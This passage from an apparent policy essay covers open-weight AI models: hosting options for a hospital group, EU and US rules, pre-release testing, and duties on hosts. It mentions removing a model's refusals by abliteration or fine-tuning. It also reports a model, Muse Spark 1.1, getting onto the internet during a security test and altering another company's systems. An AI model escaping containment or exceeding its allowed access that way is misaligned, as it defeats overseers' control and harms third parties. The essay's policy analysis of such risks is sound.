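Other sovereignty products involve different compromises. In June 2026, OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way, some including local data centres. But it had also shelved its British data-centre project, so a supplier can drop infrastructure plans too. Nvidia sells countries complete "AI factories" along with its own open-weight models. The open weights give the buyer more control over the model, but moving to another company's chips would mean rewriting a lot of software.

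Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which published the survey by Meinhardt and colleagues, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The funding doesn't seem to have softened the survey's criticism of their products.

### Open-weight models that somebody monitors

An inference provider can filter and monitor the use of an open-weight model, but it might not. Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models, and only through approved American providers, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This arrangement protects Airbnb's data from the models' developers, but it doesn't show how closely the providers look for misuse.

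A hospital that wants those safeguards has to put them in the contract. It could require filters on requests and answers, a separate log-in for each employee, and records that stay in the hospital's own account. It could also ask for notice before the provider changes the model and the right to check that the provider is running the model it promised.

A self-hosting organisation can add its own filters and logs, but it still needs chips, most of which come from American designers. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power abroad (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying companies with American headquarters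 are exempt from this requirement in those five countries. A Brazilian hospital may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American cloud company than to buy its own servers.

### A hospital group's choices

The table compares the options for a hypothetical European hospital group that uses one American closed model to draft discharge letters, summarise records and answer staff questions.

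| Option | Outage | US government order | Change of price or policy | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two American closed providers | Switches quickly, unless both fail together | No protection if the order covers both | Can move work to the other | All, but each provider sees only part of the use |
| One American and one European closed provider | Switches quickly | European provider continues, unless it relies on an American cloud | Can move work to the other | All, if the European provider is equally strict |
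| American closed model on a partner-run European cloud | Depends on that cloud | Cloud may continue but lose the model | Little protection | Refusals and filters; the developer may see less |
| American closed model on a disconnected system | Survives network failures but not its own | Installed copy probably continues without updates | Protected until the contract ends | Refusals and supplied filters; only the operator monitors |
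| Open-weight model from a European inference provider | Another provider can take over | Continues, unless the provider relies on an American cloud | Can take the same model elsewhere | Refusals, plus whatever filters and monitoring the contract requires |
| Self-hosted open-weight model with filters and logs | Survives providers' failures but not its own | Continues, though new chips may be hard to get | Can keep its current copy | Refusals, plus the hospital's own filters, log-ins and records |
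| American closed model with a self-hosted reserve | Reserve takes over | Reserve takes over, with less capable answers | Reserve gives it time to negotiate or move | All on normal days; the hospital's own while the reserve runs |

The reserve is probably the best choice for a group that can run a server competently. It has little effect on safeguards because it handles little of the work. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the ministry, that moving everything to a self-hosted model would let four more attempts at misuse succeed each year. If the group uses its reserve for only 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, the expected increase is 4 × 19/365, or about 0.2. If such a shutdown happened every year, there would be about one extra successful attempt every five years.

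The reserve needs regular use, or nobody will know whether it works. An idle server that nobody maintains could also end up open to strangers. The group could give the reserve a routine task such as sorting invoices, which leaves little room for misuse. A group without the staff to maintain a server could arrange its reserve with a European inference provider instead.

Even downloading a model's weights doesn't protect an organisation from every change of policy. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), written with the House committee on China, notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It adds that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The hospital could keep using its current copy under the existing licence but might not get the next version on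 the same terms.

### European law on open weights

The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models but partly exempts those whose models are open-source. These developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial agreements for certain uses. A developer that uses such terms can therefore lose the exemption even though anyone can download the model.

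The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the amount is

6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token. By this estimate, a model like it would cross the threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens. A capable open-weight model can therefore stay below the automatic threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

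Developers still have duties after they publish a model's weights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them and require them to withdraw a model, but a withdrawal wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

Someone who modifies a published model may take on a developer's duties for the modified version. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals by abliteration uses almost none, so it would be far below that threshold. Criminal law still applies to what people do with the model. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool may also fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, whether or not the model is open.

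### American law and Chinese models

The United States has no equivalent general duty. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asked agencies to design a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to be covered. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

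In early August, an official told CBS News that the Trump administration's AI framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not published it, but three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

Once weights are public, the most relevant part of the order is its instruction to the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, whichever model they use. Export law is less useful here because the Biden administration's 2025 rule on exporting AI weights did not cover published ones, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

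The US government has considered several measures against Chinese models but has not banned private companies from using them. In July, officials were weighing procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also examined adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which, according to the article, would effectively block American access to their technology. However, Z.AI is already on the list, and American developers still use its GLM models. The list mainly restricts exports to Z.AI rather than downloads from it.

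By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November, officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The plan was meant to discourage such use without a ban, and it was unclear whether it would become a formal rule. (A US government website had itself used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.)

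The House committees' non-binding report of 20 November recommends building American alternatives, tracking which models companies use and setting lasting rules with allies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has since asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Testing before release

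Policy can do the most before a developer publishes a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that current rules are not equipped for the risks of advanced open-weight models. One remedy would require developers to remove their own model's refusals, test what it can do without them, and publish the results.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the American review should cover open and closed models equally. He cites Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Exempting the newer model from review would make little sense, since publishing its weights would let more people modify it.

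A common objection is that testing safeguards is pointless if attackers can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, but this only partly answers the objection because the provider can monitor fine-tuning and close accounts. A better answer is to test the model after removing its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

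A harder objection is that a strict pass mark would in effect limit how capable an open-weight model can be, because no known method reliably protects refusals. If only American developers had to meet it, users might switch to Chinese models. An article on American technological power in Just Security makes this argument against shutting down open-weight development in the United States.

MacCarthy would apply the test to every model on the American market, including foreign ones. Moonshot might comply, because it earns most of its revenue from hosted access and has many foreign customers. A developer with no American business would have less reason to comply. Requiring developers to publish their results, without setting a pass mark, would burden them less, and a hospital would at least know what it is downloading.

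### Releasing in stages

When a developer publishes a model's weights only after a hosted trial, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, outsiders have time to find problems while the developer can still fix them. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July, the British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

The strongest objection to staged release is that a delay achieves nothing unless the developer is willing to cancel the release. Moonshot had already announced its date, and competition gives every developer a reason to hurry. A hosted trial also doesn't let outsiders remove the refusals from the weights and test how the model behaves without them. Developers could give selected testers the weights in confidence and agree in advance which results would stop the release. Customers who want independence would have to wait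 longer, but they could use an older model in the meantime.

### Duties on hosts and download sites

After a model is released, the law can still apply to many of the companies that distribute or run it. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy points to download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but describes companies that provide access to models as often the best placed to act.

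Inference providers could be required to identify users of the most capable models, check for serious misuse and close the accounts involved. This would restore several safeguards that customers lose when they leave a closed provider. It would inconvenience honest customers little, since most already have accounts and pay by card or invoice.

The best argument against imposing duties on hosts is that malicious users would move to their own machines or to a foreign host. Some honest customers who value confidentiality would also start self-hosting, and then nobody outside would monitor them. MacCarthy compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and wants the United States and China to cooperate on foreign hosts. His analogy fits servers better than files, because people can copy files for free. Duties on hosts would therefore do little about small models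 that run on a laptop, but they could do much more about a model with trillions of weights, because most criminals would have to rent servers to run it.

The House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Customer checks could have helped only if a company was running the model for the attacker.

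Rules that punish hosts merely for offering Chinese models, such as the liability Lawfare mentions, would probably weaken safeguards. If American inference providers stopped offering these models, a company like Airbnb would have to switch to other models or run the Chinese ones itself, with no outside provider to monitor their use.

Identity checks are harder to justify at download sites. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. One verified user could also pass the model file to thousands of others. A narrower rule would require sites to remove models advertised as never refusing requests. Security researchers would lose a convenient source, and determined users would find copies elsewhere, but casual users would have more trouble finding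 them.
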